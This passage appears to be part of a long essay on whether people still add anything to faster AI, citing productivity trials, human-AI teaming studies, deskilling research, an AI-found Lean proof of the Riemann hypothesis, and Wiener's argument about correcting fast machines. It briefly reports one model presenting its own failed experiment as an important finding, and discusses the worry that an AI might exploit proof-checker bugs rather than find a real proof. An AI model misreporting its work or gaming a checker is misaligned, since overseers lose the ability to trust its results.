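Yudkowsky and Soares think none of this will happen in time. They compare better brains, as well as implants, to a cyborg horse, which is possible in principle but could not have been built in time to race the Model T. On If Anyone Builds It, they add that even people who started work on the horse two to twenty years before the first mass-market car would not have made it as fast as a racing car before racing cars existed. They think brains are likewise much harder to improve than AI.

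The evidence so far suggests that human brains could not be improved or copied quickly enough. The enhancements available today are small, and the large ones either take twenty years, because the enhanced children have to grow up, or depend on science that nobody has done yet.

The Model T analogy is about matching the machine's speed, but a driver can steer a Model T without running as fast as it does. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably reply that a Model T has no plans of its own, and a superintelligence might. That is a fair answer, but it makes the danger depend on the machine's goals as well as its speed.

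Their conclusion also depends on when AI arrives. If machines surpass the best human researchers in 2030, a child conceived in 2027 will be two or three years old. If an international agreement delays that until 2060, she will be in her early thirties, with perhaps ten years of research behind her. There might also have been time for five years of repeated selection before her birth, if somebody had solved the problem of making eggs and sperm. The horse argument therefore works against people who rely on enhancement while AI development continues at full speed, but it is much weaker against people who want to slow AI down and use the time for enhancement.

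The timetable for enhancement depends partly on AI, however. AI traces the neurons in brain scans and helps build the scores used to rank embryos, so a ban that covered these tools would also slow enhancement. Faster AI could speed up the research and might eventually deliver a working emulation. But children born from selected embryos would still take just as long to grow up, and if emulating a brain required superhuman AI, emulation would come only after machines had overtaken humans.

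Yudkowsky and Soares are among those who want to use the time. They support enhancing human intelligence because they think smarter people might help humanity "find a way out of this mess", not so that people can compete with superintelligence. They say enhancement is no substitute for halting AI research.

If today's methods raised every child's IQ by 7 points, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would rise roughly fourfold, from about one in 740 to one in 170. This could greatly help science. But if only one birth in a hundred involved selection, the number of such people would rise by only about 3%, and none of the extra people would start work before the late 2040s.

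## Does a person still add anything to a faster machine?

For at least the next twenty years, most people will have to work with machines using the brains they already have. The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider thought this could go very well. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he compared the partnership he hoped for to that of a fig tree and a wasp. The wasp pollinates the tree, which can't reproduce without it, and depends on the tree for food. In Licklider's partnership, people would set the goals, think of hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between.

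Licklider's evidence was a record of his own working hours in 1957. He had spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting ready to think. He once spent several hours making six sets of measurements comparable, then saw the answer in a few seconds. He admitted that one man's record wasn't much evidence, and he hoped he wasn't typical.

Licklider conceded that machines would probably outdo the human brain at most kinds of thinking eventually. He guessed that people would first have about 15 years of working closely with computers, though it might be "10 or 500". In June 2026 an OpenAI employee known as roon asked what a "low tech meat brain" would do amid such machinery. In Licklider's terms, roon was asking whether the years of close partnership are nearly over.

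### The arithmetic of the slow step

Suppose that a project used to take one unit of time. A share *h* of that time stays human, and a machine does the rest *s* times faster. The project now takes *h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*, so

total speedup = 1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and Thorstad applied the same rule to experiments that nobody can speed up. If *s* is 1,000, the project goes about 10 times faster when people still do a tenth of the work, and about 91 times faster when they do a hundredth.

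| Share that stays human | Machine 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 15% (Licklider's diary) | 4.3 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

When people still do part of the work, making an already fast machine faster hardly speeds up the whole job. If the human share is 10%, replacing a machine that is a thousand times faster than a person with one that is a million times faster raises the overall speedup from 9.9 times to 10. Keeping the first machine and cutting the human share to 1% raises it to 91 times. A company in a hurry therefore has a strong reason to remove people, whether or not they were doing the work well.

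The formula also explains why people can look useless next to a fast machine. If a person still does 10 hours of a 100-hour project and the machine finishes the other 90 hours of work in under six minutes, the person accounts for 99% of the time the project now takes, even though those ten hours might be the most valuable part of it.

The formula assumes that using a machine adds no work, which is too generous to machines. Somebody has to write instructions, wait, read the output and repair it. If this takes a share *c* of the original time, the project takes *h* + *c* + (1 − *h*)/*s* of the original time, which can easily be more than 1, making the project slower than it was without the machine.

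That seems to have happened in a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that experienced open-source developers took 20% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools. If the developers had still done half of the work themselves and AI had done the other half ten times faster, they would have finished in 55% of the original time. On those assumptions, instructing and correcting the AI must have added another 65% of the original time, bringing the total to 120%. The developers didn't notice the slowdown and told the researchers that AI had made them about 20% faster.

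METR started a second trial in August 2025 but considers the results unreliable. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do any tasks without AI, and they are probably the ones AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

Newer evidence suggests that AI now speeds up technical work, though not enormously. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, the median worker said that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The developers' mistake in 2025 is a good reason to distrust that figure.

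METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot that objectively measured how much AI models helped people. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training AI models run faster, and METR randomly assigned them to use either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. These hours measure human effort, so the better model reduced the work people had to do as well as the machine's.

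The best company-wide estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed four-fifths of the acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the result properly.

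If the figure of a twofold speedup is right, the formula suggests that, roughly, machines do half the work almost instantly and the other half takes as long as it always did. The slow half would include waiting for training runs and for people. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but a doubling is still far from Kurzweil's century of progress in an hour.

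A scientist who can hand only a small part of her work to AI gains much less. If AI saved her seven hours in a 40-hour week, she would be about 1.2 times as fast. If it also suggested hypotheses faster than she could test them, testing would become the slow step.

### When the pair does worse than the machine

All these figures compare a person who has AI with a person who has less of it or none, so they can't show what a person adds to the machine, which is what roon wanted to know. Finding that out requires comparing a person and machine together with the machine alone, which researchers do less often.

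In 1998 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which each could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov explained that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. He also described a 2005 online tournament that allowed any mixture of people and computers. Two American amateurs using three computers won, beating grandmasters who also had good machines. Kasparov credited their better process for deciding which program to trust and when.

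This became a favourite story among people who hoped for a permanent partnership. But programs kept improving, and a human partner now has little to correct. In top correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs, almost every game is a draw.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, looked for the same pattern elsewhere by pooling 106 experiments. On average, a person working with an AI did better than a person alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The pair did better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

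Adding a person to the AI raised accuracy in one of the experiments and lowered it in another. In identifying birds from photographs, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%.

Simple arithmetic explains why a human reviewer can be helpful one year and harmful the next without getting any worse. Suppose that a person reviews a machine's answers, corrects half of the wrong ones, and wrongly changes 5% of the right ones:

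| Machine alone, right answers out of 100 | Mistakes corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right answers after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 3 | 77 |
| 90 | 5 | 4.5 | 90.5 |
| 99 | 0.5 | 4.95 | 94.6 |

The reviewer helps a great deal with the weakest machine, but with the strongest she causes nearly ten mistakes for each one she corrects. To avoid adding more mistakes than she corrects there, she would have to change no more than about one right answer in 200 to a wrong one. People who review a very accurate machine therefore need to know when to accept its answers, which is hard if they can't tell its rare mistakes from right answers that surprise them.

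Most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled involved decisions like these, made with AI systems now years out of date. In the few that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, the pair tended to come out ahead, though not by enough to rule out chance.

A trial with a more capable model gave a similar result for decisions. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors written descriptions of difficult cases. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and doctors with only their usual reference sources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors gained little from using a model that outperformed them. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-4, because the researchers wrote its instructions carefully and the cases were already summarised. In a clinic, someone first has to gather that information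 from the patient.

### Designing experiments and choosing questions

Licklider gave people the hypotheses and the judgement, and left routine work to the machines. That division no longer matches what machines can do. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well AI models and human experts choose experiments in AI research. They recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and set eight problems. The test worked like this:

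1. The researcher, human or AI, described an experiment in words.
2. A separate AI agent, the same one for everybody, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the result.
3. The researcher interpreted the result and proposed the next experiment, until the 40 hours on a single AI chip (or five days in all) ran out.

Programming skill therefore made no difference to the score. For each problem, Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt and calculated

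efficiency = chip hours the expert needed ÷ chip hours the model needed for the same result

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, so it would need about 17 hours to get as far as the best expert got in 40. That score is based on only eight problems, so the true value could be between 1.15 and 4.37. An average run cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, though the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

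The experts had to design their experiments and interpret the results without AI, so nobody knows whether an expert working with Opus 5.5 would have beaten Opus 5.5 alone. There are some hints that she might. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could treat a lucky score as an improvement. But a person might need to put this method in the instructions only once, and every copy of the model could then follow it.

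Jaffe and Sherburn used another AI model to classify 540 of the solutions that models had submitted, and it found no genuinely new component in any of them or in the experts' solutions. Most of the human solutions combined several published methods, as did those of the better models. The common objection that machines only recombine what people have invented therefore applies to these experts too. Inventing a new component may well matter for major discoveries, but involving a person doesn't guarantee it.

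The problems in TasteVal also suit machines because each came with a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be due to chance, and the comparison with the experts is a little unfair to the model, since they could see their scores. Still, most research questions don't come with a score, and Jaffe and Sherburn did not test whether models could choose problems worth solving.

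People still have an advantage on work without a clear score. Epoch AI gave models some of its regular tasks, such as planning a research project or designing a chart, and graded the results by its standards for staff. In October 2026, the best two models met 65% of those standards, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment in which it allowed other models too little text to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

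The November round had the same outcome. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's benchmark index. In October, the models had done better at clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than at work that required judgement. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of the house style and asked it to design a graphic. The model's graphic was cluttered, while a human designer's was clean and simple.

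Models did just as poorly when METR asked them to design new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A likely reason is that during training, companies can automatically reward a model for a program that runs or a proof that a computer has checked, but it may take years to find out whether a research direction was good.

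In political science, a person currently adds more by choosing the question than by designing the study. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models could design better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Judging research ideas is hard for people too. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, counting the proposal that experienced researchers preferred as the right answer. Anthropic estimates that another human researcher would agree with 77% of these answers, compared with 50% for random guessing.

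In all of these tests, people decide what counts as a good answer. A model that disagrees with researchers about a proposal loses a mark, even if the researchers were wrong to reject it. The Epoch and METR results are harder to dismiss, because those organisations wanted to use the work they got and couldn't.

### What happens when the help goes away

Relying on a machine may weaken the judgement a person could add to its work. The best-known evidence for this is also some of the weakest. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) used caps to record the brain activity of 54 people writing essays at MIT. One group used ChatGPT, another a search engine, and the third neither. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain areas. After the first session, 83% of them could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just handed in, compared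 with 11% in each of the other groups.

In the last session, people who had used ChatGPT had to write without it, and their brain connections were again weaker than those of people who had practised unaided. Only 18 people came back for that session, which is too few to settle anything, and weaker connections are not brain damage. People who let a machine write an essay have less to do, so one would expect their brains to be less busy.

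In a much larger experiment, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students to practise mathematics with or without a chatbot, then gave them an exam without it. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without one, but 17% worse in the exam. A second version, which gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, raised practice scores even more and did almost no harm to exam scores.

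Unlike those students, who had failed to learn a skill, an expert might lose one she already had. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to spot growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies without AI, the doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% in the three months after. That is a large drop for such a short time, but the study did not assign patients at random, so other changes may explain some of it.

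Losing a skill doesn't matter much if the machine is always there and always better, as with long division, but it does matter if the person is supposed to catch the machine's mistakes. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar set of tools, some with AI help and some without. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code.

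A small drop in skill would make the reviewer in the table above introduce more mistakes than she corrects. With a machine that is right 90% of the time, she corrects five wrong answers in every hundred and spoils 4.5 right ones. If her ability to find mistakes fell by a fifth, about as much as the Polish doctors' did, she would correct only four and still spoil 4.5.

### Improving the result or delaying it

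A person improves the result when the mistakes she prevents cost more than the mistakes she introduces and the time she takes. As machines get better, there are fewer mistakes to prevent. As they get faster, the time becomes more expensive. An hour spent checking a machine that works a thousand times faster than a person holds up work that would once have taken a person about six months. (There can be other reasons to make the machine wait, such as keeping a human approval as a safeguard.)

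On present evidence, a person mostly hinders the machine when the task has a clear score and the machine is already better at it. In the 1950s, such tasks included little more than calculating and plotting graphs. They came to include chess some time after 2005, and some of the work of designing experiments by late 2026. The change usually happens one task at a time. For example, Epoch dropped simple charts from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates such charts in its daily work.

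People still improve the result when nobody can say in advance what a good answer looks like, or when they know something the machine does not. For example, a client may be the only one who knows which of two acceptable plans she prefers. Machines will probably become better judges of research questions and may learn to guess a client's wishes quite accurately, but she is the one who can correct a wrong guess.

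Licklider expected people to go on setting the goals "at least in the early years". Setting goals takes very little time. If someone spends one hour deciding what she wants from a project that used to take 1,000 hours, and a machine does the rest a thousand times faster, the whole project still goes 500 times faster. If she then spends 100 hours checking that she got what she wanted, the speedup falls to about 10 times.

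## Can people understand what faster machines discover?

A client can save most of those 100 hours of checking if a program she has good reason to trust does the work. Mathematicians are now in this position. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Many people consider it the most important problem in mathematics. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of code, probably more than people have ever written in the same language, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Within a day, mathematicians were sure the proof was correct, although none of them had read it through.

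### How a small program checks a long proof

The language is called Lean. A journal proof skips steps that an expert can fill in, whereas a formal proof includes every step, down to the basic rules of logic. Authors can build on Lean's library, mathlib. Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) counts nearly 300,000 theorems in its 2.5 million lines.

Checking a proof works like this:

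1. Lean translates the author's code into a very long series of elementary steps.
2. A small program, the kernel, tests whether each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results by one of a fixed set of rules.
3. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof.

Suppose earlier steps have established "*n* is even" and "if *n* is even, then *n*² is even", and the next step is "*n*² is even". The kernel only has to confirm that the "*n* is even" in the first statement matches the one in the second. The check doesn't depend on what even numbers are, or on whether the step came from a great mathematician or an AI that often makes things up.

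People therefore have to trust the kernel instead of the 17 million lines, but kernels can have faults too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spate of bugs that AI models helped to find in 2026, and the worry that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner has not seen an AI try this unless somebody asked it to. The usual precaution is to run several checkers written by different people, since they are unlikely to share a fault. Breitner also created a checker, con-leche, with a proof that it can never accept a false result, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

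The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that several independent checkers accepted Alpöge's proof. One of them took less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

A proof checker can't verify that the theorem in the code means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The Lean version looks right, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove this statement, but a subtler mistake could turn a hard theorem into an easy one, and a checker would accept the proof.

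For the Riemann hypothesis this was a small risk. Experts had already examined the statement in mathlib, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Other cases need more human reading. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, depends on over 10,000 lines of new code, which would take 28 hours to read at ten seconds a line. When OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026, 290 of them came with Lean code, and Xena found that the code for about 38 of them didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that this code did, but a reader who saw only that it passed could easily have assumed so.

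### Ten seconds a line

Reading the whole of Alpöge's proof at the same ten seconds a line would take

17,000,000 lines × 10 s ÷ 3,600 ≈ 47,000 hours

or about 24 years at 2,000 working hours a year. The checker was roughly 100,000 times as fast.

Nobody has to read that version any more. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in two editions on 25 November. Rubinstein checked the shorter edition, and it passed.

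| Version | Lines | Reading time | Full-time work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | 17,000,000 | 47,000 hours | 24 years |
| Readable edition, 25 November | 300,000 | 833 hours | 21 weeks |
| Compact edition, 25 November | 76,000 | 211 hours | 5 weeks |

A mathematician would have done better to wait for the compact edition than to start on the original. Someone who read the original for eight hours a day from its release would have finished less than a thousandth of it by the time the compact edition appeared.

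Line counts are a poor guide to difficulty, though. Sernau's readable edition is four times as long as the compact one, presumably because the extra lines make it easier to follow. Ten seconds is only enough to read a line, which may cite a theorem that takes a graduate student months to learn.

Machines can write these proofs far faster than anyone can read them. Hales says that the formal proof of Kepler's conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 years of work and has about 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines proving Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. At that rate, it wrote about 137 lines in the ten seconds a person might take to read one.

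### What mathematicians have understood so far

Four days after the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes this remark and Alpöge's admission that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

The outline, at least, soon became clear. The zeta function is a formula whose zeros, the points where it equals zero, control how the primes are spread. Each zero is a complex number, and the hypothesis says that every zero, apart from some well-understood ones, has a real part of exactly ½. Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, sets out the argument, which in simplified form goes like this:

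1. Let *R*(*x*) measure how far a weighted count of the primes up to *x* rises above its expected value. The proof establishes a ceiling: for any small positive *δ*, *R*(*x*) is at most *C* × *x*^(−½ + *δ*) once *x* is large enough, where *C* is a constant.
2. A zero with a real part above ½ would break such a ceiling. If the real part were 0.75, for example, *R*(*x*) would have to exceed *x*^(−0.3) again and again, however large *x* became.
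3. With *δ* = 0.1, the ceiling is *C* × *x*^(−0.4). This eventually falls below *x*^(−0.3) whatever the value of *C*, so there can't be such a zero.
4. These zeros come in pairs on opposite sides of ½. If there are none above ½, there are none below it.

*How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), an illustrated guide, describes the later steps as well understood and step 1 as the difficult part. Liu spends about seven pages on the closing argument and about 600 on the rest. Even so, the strategy for step 1 fits in a few sentences. The proof constructs a family of highly symmetrical functions and estimates a kind of volume for it in two ways. One estimate gives an upper limit that shrinks as *R*(*x*) grows, and the other gives a lower limit. If *R*(*x*) were too large, the upper limit would be below the lower one, which is impossible.

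A reader can know this strategy without understanding why the two limits hold. Two days after the release, Rubinstein had a 265-page guide that reduced step 1 to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms but didn't fully prove any of them. By the end of the month, Liu's paper gave a complete proof in ordinary mathematical prose, using published results and without referring to the Lean code. On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) offered a short derivation but left out the proof of a key arithmetic bound. So far, the short accounts explain the easier parts, while the hard part still takes hundreds of pages.

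Both Rubinstein and Liu had help from AI models, so people are already using AI to understand what machines discover. At an hour per page, reading Liu's roughly 700 pages would take about four months of full-time work, so it is too early to say how many mathematicians will understand the proof.

The proof's ideas are not especially alien, which may help people understand it. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* cites the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March 2026 that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new link between distant areas. As far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new type of mathematics. Zador, who is not a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to that of the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997 by searching further ahead than any person could. If the comparison is fair, the main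 obstacles to following this proof are its length and the number of fields it draws on.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that something this hard to follow isn't a proof at all. By their definition, a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. They are right that mathematicians want more from a proof than a guarantee. But the definition doesn't make the hypothesis any less true, and it oddly implies that the same argument would have gradually become a proof as people wrote better explanations of it. It seems simpler to say that Alpöge released a proof and that people are still working out what it means. Tao wants mathematicians to give more credit for this later work, which he calls "proof digestion". McBurnett quotes Tao's hope that a result will eventually be "given its right proof rather than its first proof".

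### Teaching grandmasters a machine's ideas

Most discoveries don't come with a proof that a program can check. A chess program can show that a plan wins without showing the idea behind it, so players who want to learn the idea have to extract it from the program. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to do this in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself.

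AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in these numbers:

1. They took positions where AlphaZero clearly preferred one line of play to another.
2. They searched for a set of weights that gave the positions in the chosen line a higher total than those in the rejected line, using as few of the numbers as possible. If a chosen position were (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) and a rejected one (0.3, 0.1, 0.4), for example, putting all the weight on the second number would separate them.
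3. They kept a concept only if it was teachable. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that strongly showed the concept, and tested whether it then played better moves in other positions of the same kind.
4. They also required it to be new to people, meaning that patterns from AlphaZero's own games described it better than patterns from human games did.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in some of these positions. Next they studied positions alongside AlphaZero's moves, without any verbal explanation of the concepts. When they tried a new set of positions, all four found AlphaZero's moves more often than they had at the start.

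This is good evidence that people can learn something from a machine that plays far better than they do, but weak evidence about how much. Four players are too few to give a reliable figure for the improvement, and because all four received the teaching, nobody knows how much they would have gained from practice alone. The players may also have learned to recognise AlphaZero's style without being able to say why its moves were good.

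The third step removed every concept that the weaker program couldn't learn. That was sensible for finding good lessons, but it meant the experiment couldn't show whether AlphaZero had concepts that no grandmaster could understand.

### Are some truths closed to human minds?

Vinge thought that machines would have ideas beyond the reach of a human mind at any speed, just as human insights would be beyond a dog's mind however fast it ran. Nobody can run the experiment, but it is hard to believe that a faster dog could work out algebra. The comparison doesn't show, however, that the gap between people and superintelligent machines would be like the gap between dogs and people.

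The philosopher Colin McGinn gave a reason to think so in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't be stretched far enough to understand it. His general argument is roughly this:

1. Different kinds of mind can form different concepts. Some that a monkey can form are closed to a rat, and some that a person can form are closed to a monkey.
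2. The human mind is one more kind of evolved mind.
3. So some truths may be closed to people as well.

McGinn's main example is consciousness. People learn about their experiences by looking inward and about neurons by observing brains, and neither method reveals anything about what the other studies. He concludes that people cannot form the concept that would connect the two, although the connection is entirely natural and another kind of mind might find it obvious.

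The first premise is well supported. The second is true but incomplete, because people can use language, writing and mathematics to acquire concepts that evolution never gave them. Physicists reason successfully about spaces with more than three dimensions, which nobody can picture. So the argument shows that closure is possible, but not that it ever happens. The example of consciousness doesn't show that either, since people have solved many problems after centuries of failure.

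Closure is also hard to demonstrate, because anyone who could explain the closed theory would understand it. If Lean verified a machine's proof of a theorem that people could state, and the best mathematicians couldn't say why the theorem was true after a century of trying, that would still be some evidence of closure. The Riemann hypothesis looks like a poor candidate, because people understood so much of the proof within two weeks.

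The physicist David Deutsch denies that any explanation is closed to people. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that any mind can. One can set out the part of his case that concerns machines as follows:

1. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another computer can, given enough time and memory.
2. A person with enough paper can do the same.
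3. A machine's thinking is a program, so a person could in principle carry out every step of it.
4. Machines can therefore surpass people only in speed and memory, and tools can extend both.

The first premise is a basic result of computer science, and the second is plainly true. The problem is the step from the third to the fourth. Carrying out the steps of an argument is different from understanding it, as the philosopher John Searle pointed out in 1980. He imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. Similarly, someone who did the Lean kernel's checks by hand, going through every step of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, would know that the hypothesis was true but might have no more idea why than when she began.

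Deutsch, who doesn't equate explaining with following rules, replies that people became universal explainers by crossing a threshold, much as a computer becomes general-purpose once it has a few basic abilities. Dogs are below the threshold, so Deutsch can accept everything Vinge says about them, but he thinks that minds above it can gain only speed and memory. He adds that believing in things no person could ever explain is much like believing in the supernatural. This seems too quick, because a fact that people could never explain could still have an ordinary explanation that some other mind understands. The idea of a threshold is more promising because it fits the huge range of things people have learned to explain, but that record includes only the successes, so it can't show that there is no second, higher threshold.

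### Explanations longer than a lifetime

Even if Deutsch is right, people may not be able to follow machines in practice. A mathematician who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years can read about 29 million lines at ten seconds each. That is enough time to read Alpöge's original proof. A proof ten times as long would take her about 236 years, so she would finish less than a fifth of it in her career, even though she could in principle understand all of it.

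Tools and colleagues can help. The compact edition cut the length of the proof by a factor of more than 200, and another cut of that size would bring even the 236-year proof down to about a year. But some proofs can't be shortened enough. If a computer could use a formula to calculate, from the length of any provable statement, a maximum length for its shortest proof, it could determine whether a statement was provable by trying every proof up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for all statements, so no such formula exists. Some fairly short theorems therefore have no proof short enough for anyone to read. Mathematicians may not care about those theorems, and nobody has yet shown that they include an important one.

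Colleagues can also divide a long explanation between them. If 20 people each mastered a different twentieth, each part would have someone who understood it, but perhaps no one would understand how the parts fit together. Science has worked somewhat like this for a long time. Many separate discoveries are easier to divide than one long explanation. One mathematician reading a paper a week would need about 14 years to read the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release, but 722 mathematicians could read them all in a week. They would have no time for anything else that week, and they would be a week behind if another release arrived in the meantime.

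On Deutsch's view, people might always be able to understand what faster machines discover, but still understand a smaller share of it every year.

### Understanding the machines themselves

In 2026 the computer scientists Eric Horvitz and Robert West warned that people have less and less time left to understand AI systems. Such a deadline matters less in mathematics. If a machine proved the Riemann hypothesis, the proof would still be valid in twenty years, and people could take that long to study it.

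People have less time to study an AI system, because they need to understand it while they are using it. DeepMind announced AlphaZero in 2017, and Schut and colleagues published their attempt to teach its ideas six years later. That delay did not harm chess players. But if a model helped run a power grid and its developer replaced it every six months, researchers who took six years to understand it would be explaining a system twelve versions out of date.

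## Can people direct machines that act faster than they can follow?

An explanation that arrives twelve versions late is no use to the people running a power grid. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned of such delays when learning machines could do little more than play draughts, though they could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He thought people might always be able to understand their machines sooner or later, but perhaps not until the machines had finished. His argument runs roughly like this:

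1. Machines do some tasks much faster than people can work out what the machines are doing.
2. To correct a machine, people need a way to change its course and the information that it has gone wrong.
3. If the machine finishes before that information arrives, and nobody can undo the result, the correction comes too late.
4. People often give a machine a goal that differs from what they really want.
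5. So before they start a fast machine whose actions are irrevocable, they had better be sure that its goal is the right one.

Steps 1 and 3 are about speed, but steps 2 and 4 are about understanding and can cause trouble even when the machine is slow. In Wiener's example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output goes bankrupt because he keeps production running six months too long. He could have switched it off on any day of those six months, but he didn't know that the bottles weren't selling. Wiener compares such an owner to a patient with healthy muscles who can't stand up because he can't feel the position of his legs.

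Step 5 asks a great deal, because few people can say exactly what they want. The best reply to Wiener is that they don't have to if they can keep the machine's actions small or reversible. The harm a machine does is roughly

harm per minute × minutes until somebody stops it

How much a machine does before a person intervenes depends on how fast it acts and how long the person takes to react. People can reduce that amount by reacting faster or by slowing the machine down, and they can limit it by deciding in advance when the machine must stop.

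### Half a second on the stock market

For years, machines have traded in financial markets faster than people can follow. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), the physicist Neil Johnson and his colleagues searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for very brief crashes and spikes. They defined a crash as at least ten consecutive falls in price, totalling more than 0.8%, within 1.5 seconds, and a spike as the equivalent rise. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, or about 14 per trading day. An earlier version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), describes a change in the market's behaviour at short durations, with frequent spikes lasting less than 950 milliseconds and frequent crashes lasting less than 650, which is about how long a chess grandmaster takes to notice that her king is in check.

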